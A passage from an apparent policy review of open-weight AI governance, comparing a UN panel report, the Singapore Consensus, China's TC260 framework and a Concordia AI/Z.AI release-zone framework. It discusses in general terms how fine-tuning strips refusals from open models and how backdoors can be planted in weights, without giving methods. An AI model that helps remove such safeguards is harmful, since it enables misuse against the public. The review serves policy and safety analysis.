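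The same loss of control benefits many users. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off access, as Anthropic did worldwide after the American export order of June 2026. The United Nations panel calls this a sovereignty advantage, but adds that fine-tuning can degrade or remove safeguards and that the developer cannot step in when someone misuses the model. The panel considers it important to close the resulting safety gap between open and closed models as open models reach abilities that could threaten national infrastructure, but it offers no technical method for doing so.

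The panel's evidence of actual harm is uneven. It cites research in which researchers fine-tuned small open models until they were as persuasive as the leading ones. This result has little to do with refusals, because the researchers added an ability rather than removing a restriction. The panel also warns that offenders can fine-tune open models on child sexual abuse material. It reports that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, but does not say how many came from open models.

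The panel lists biological weapons among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It wrote that studies show AI is lowering the expertise a person needs, but that the extent of the risk is unknown. This differs sharply from NTIA's claim in 2024 that no model gave any help beyond the internet, but governments still cannot tell from it how much danger a model without refusals would add.

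Leading developers have begun to hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but the panel objects that they choose these thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside checks. Tse and colleagues cite the panel as arguing that shared, standardised thresholds are urgently needed. The panel's own wording is milder. It wrote that rapid international action on shared standards could help avoid a race to the bottom, and that bodies such as the UN could help coordinate harmonised safety benchmarks. Benchmarks measure a model's abilities but don't set the level at which those abilities become too dangerous. The panel did not suggest a level of ability at which developers should keep the weights private.

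Even a common benchmark would need a rule about which version of a model to test. The panel wants evaluators to assess the whole system that people use, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. This works for a closed model, because the company knows what it is selling. But people build thousands of different systems on a popular open-weight model, some with the refusals removed, and most do not exist yet when the developer decides whether to release the model. The panel notes that researchers consistently want safety tests before publication, but it does not specify that testers should remove the safeguards first.

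According to a press release from the United Nations (2026), the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### A research agenda from Singapore

The meeting behind the 2026 Singapore Consensus took place from 17 to 19 May, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, a page from IMDA, the Singapore government agency for digital media and communications. Bengio and colleagues drew the research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and similar lists of priorities, then revised the text over several rounds of comments from participants, including AI developers and government representatives. Andrew Yao, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang, all of Tsinghua University in Beijing, sat on the steering committee.

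Tse and colleagues list the Consensus among reports that stress the urgency of open-weight risks, including the removal of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues want governments and companies to invest enough in safety research for it to keep pace with the models' abilities. A research agenda cannot require developers to reach a particular level of tamper resistance before they publish weights.

More research could still change which models companies may release, because the EU Code's limit on publishing weights depends on how well safeguards survive fine-tuning.

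The summary that accompanies Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* highlights autonomous agents and the growth in misuse and incidents, rather than open weights, as the main additions to the 2026 edition. Autonomous agents have their own companion report. Tse and colleagues also cite the Consensus on how flaws spread. If many products depend on the same few open models, an unnoticed weakness can make them all fail in related ways.

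The reviews' support for one another is weaker evidence than it may appear, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and served on the steering committee in Singapore. Brian Tse of Concordia AI also served on that committee and worked on the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI. Better evidence that people can easily remove refusals is that several separate teams have done it.

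### TC260 on open models

China's own guidance could affect open-weight models more than either of these documents, since Chinese companies publish so many of the most used ones. The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the committee released it on 14 September, following versions in 2024 and 2025. Research institutes and companies helped prepare it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

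Companies do not have to follow the framework. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that 华侨网 reprinted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them. Chinese developers therefore have a practical reason to take it seriously.

TC260 lists unreliable safety mechanisms as a risk and finds fault with both open and closed models. People may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open model, and nobody can update or repair every copy. In a closed model, the developer alone designs the safeguards, outsiders find them hard to check, and users cannot adjust them. The complaint about adjustment conflicts somewhat with the concern about removal, because a user who can adjust a safeguard can often switch it off. TC260 does not explain how to let users adjust safeguards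 without also letting them remove those safeguards.

The committee describes the removal of safeguards from open models accurately, but in a single sentence that gives no evidence or costs. It does not distinguish refusals, which people can undo for a few dollars, from the filtering of training data. The next risk it lists is that attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant hidden backdoors in them. When it describes how AI lets unskilled people carry out complex cyberattacks through instructions in ordinary language, it does not separate open models from closed ones.

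TC260's general method is also hard to apply to open weights. The method grades risks by an AI system's capability, where people use it and how widely, and then matches the precautions to the grade. A developer can measure a model's capability before publishing the weights, but can only guess who will use the model and for what. A cautious developer would have to assume the most dangerous use the model makes possible, which is close to what the EU Code requires.

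Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already noticed growing Chinese concern about the abuse of open-source models. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 responded by asking developers and open-source communities to work out shared rules. They should tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and the security duties that come with it, and specify which uses are prohibited. Tse and colleagues attribute this advice to the 2025 version in their text but cite the 2026 version. Wen's interviewer said the 2026 version sets out prohibited conduct for people who download open models, so the committee seems to have kept at least that part.

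Each of these rules would help with a different problem. Telling users about risks could keep some of them from weakening a model's refusals by accident. With clear security duties, a company would know that it has to add its own filters and monitoring. A hosting platform could cite a list of prohibited uses as grounds for taking down a version that someone has altered to help with crime, though the list will not stop a criminal.

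However, some people who use a model may never see the rules. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that people who upload altered versions of a model do not reliably include the original restrictions on use. Those most likely to miss the restrictions include people who want a version without refusals.

### From reviews to steps for developers

In 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published an unofficial framework that applies these concerns to developers' decisions. Its main proposal is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.AI has an interest in the outcome because it publishes the GLM models.

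Suppose a developer decides that a closed model becomes too dangerous when it can break into well-defended company networks. Below that level, the developer relies on filters and account checks to catch most abuse. Those protections disappear once the weights are public, so the developer might set the limit for an open-weight model lower, at the ability to attack small, poorly defended networks. The British and American institutes found roughly that ability in Kimi K3.

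Tse and colleagues advise developers to do the following:

- Before training, estimate how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows with the size of the model.
- Before release, simulate attackers who alter the weights, and give auditors full access to the model. Compare the results with what people can already do using closed models and other tools.
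- Test again after any important change to the training, the model's tools or the way of releasing it.
- After release, watch for altered versions on public sites and share warnings with other developers and platforms.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model to do harm | Publish the weights |
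| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protective measures | Limit access, for example to vetted researchers or an API, or open it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

The condition for the green zone is the most useful part. It applies to the altered model, so a developer cannot meet it by showing that the original refuses harmful requests. OpenAI also based its case for releasing gpt-oss on an altered version of the model. As Tse and colleagues describe them, TC260's rules for users contain no comparable condition for release.

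Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer will delay publication because of a risk of misuse. However, Tse and colleagues do not report what the evaluations found or whether anyone tested GLM-5.3 without its refusals, so the example is not evidence that the weights were safe to publish.

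The framework gives no figure for how much lower the limit should be for open weights. Developers are to make an overall judgement based on the model's ability, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Two companies could easily place the same model in different zones.

Some of the advice also conflicts. Tse and colleagues want only light measures for open models well behind the best closed ones. But if the best closed models are already far past the danger level, an open model well behind them may be past it too. Its developer would then have to follow the stricter advice about the altered model instead.

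The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. NTIA was less sure in 2024, because people can give an open model more permissions than its developer intended.

Society's ability to withstand harm is the hardest of the four factors to apply to published weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another. The United Nations panel considers poorer countries especially vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer means of limiting the damage. Those countries also stand to gain a great deal from models they can adapt to their own languages. A company can restrict a closed model to certain countries, but it cannot restrict weights that anyone can download. It therefore has to decide whether to judge an open release by the countries best able to cope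 or by the most exposed ones, and the framework does not specify which.
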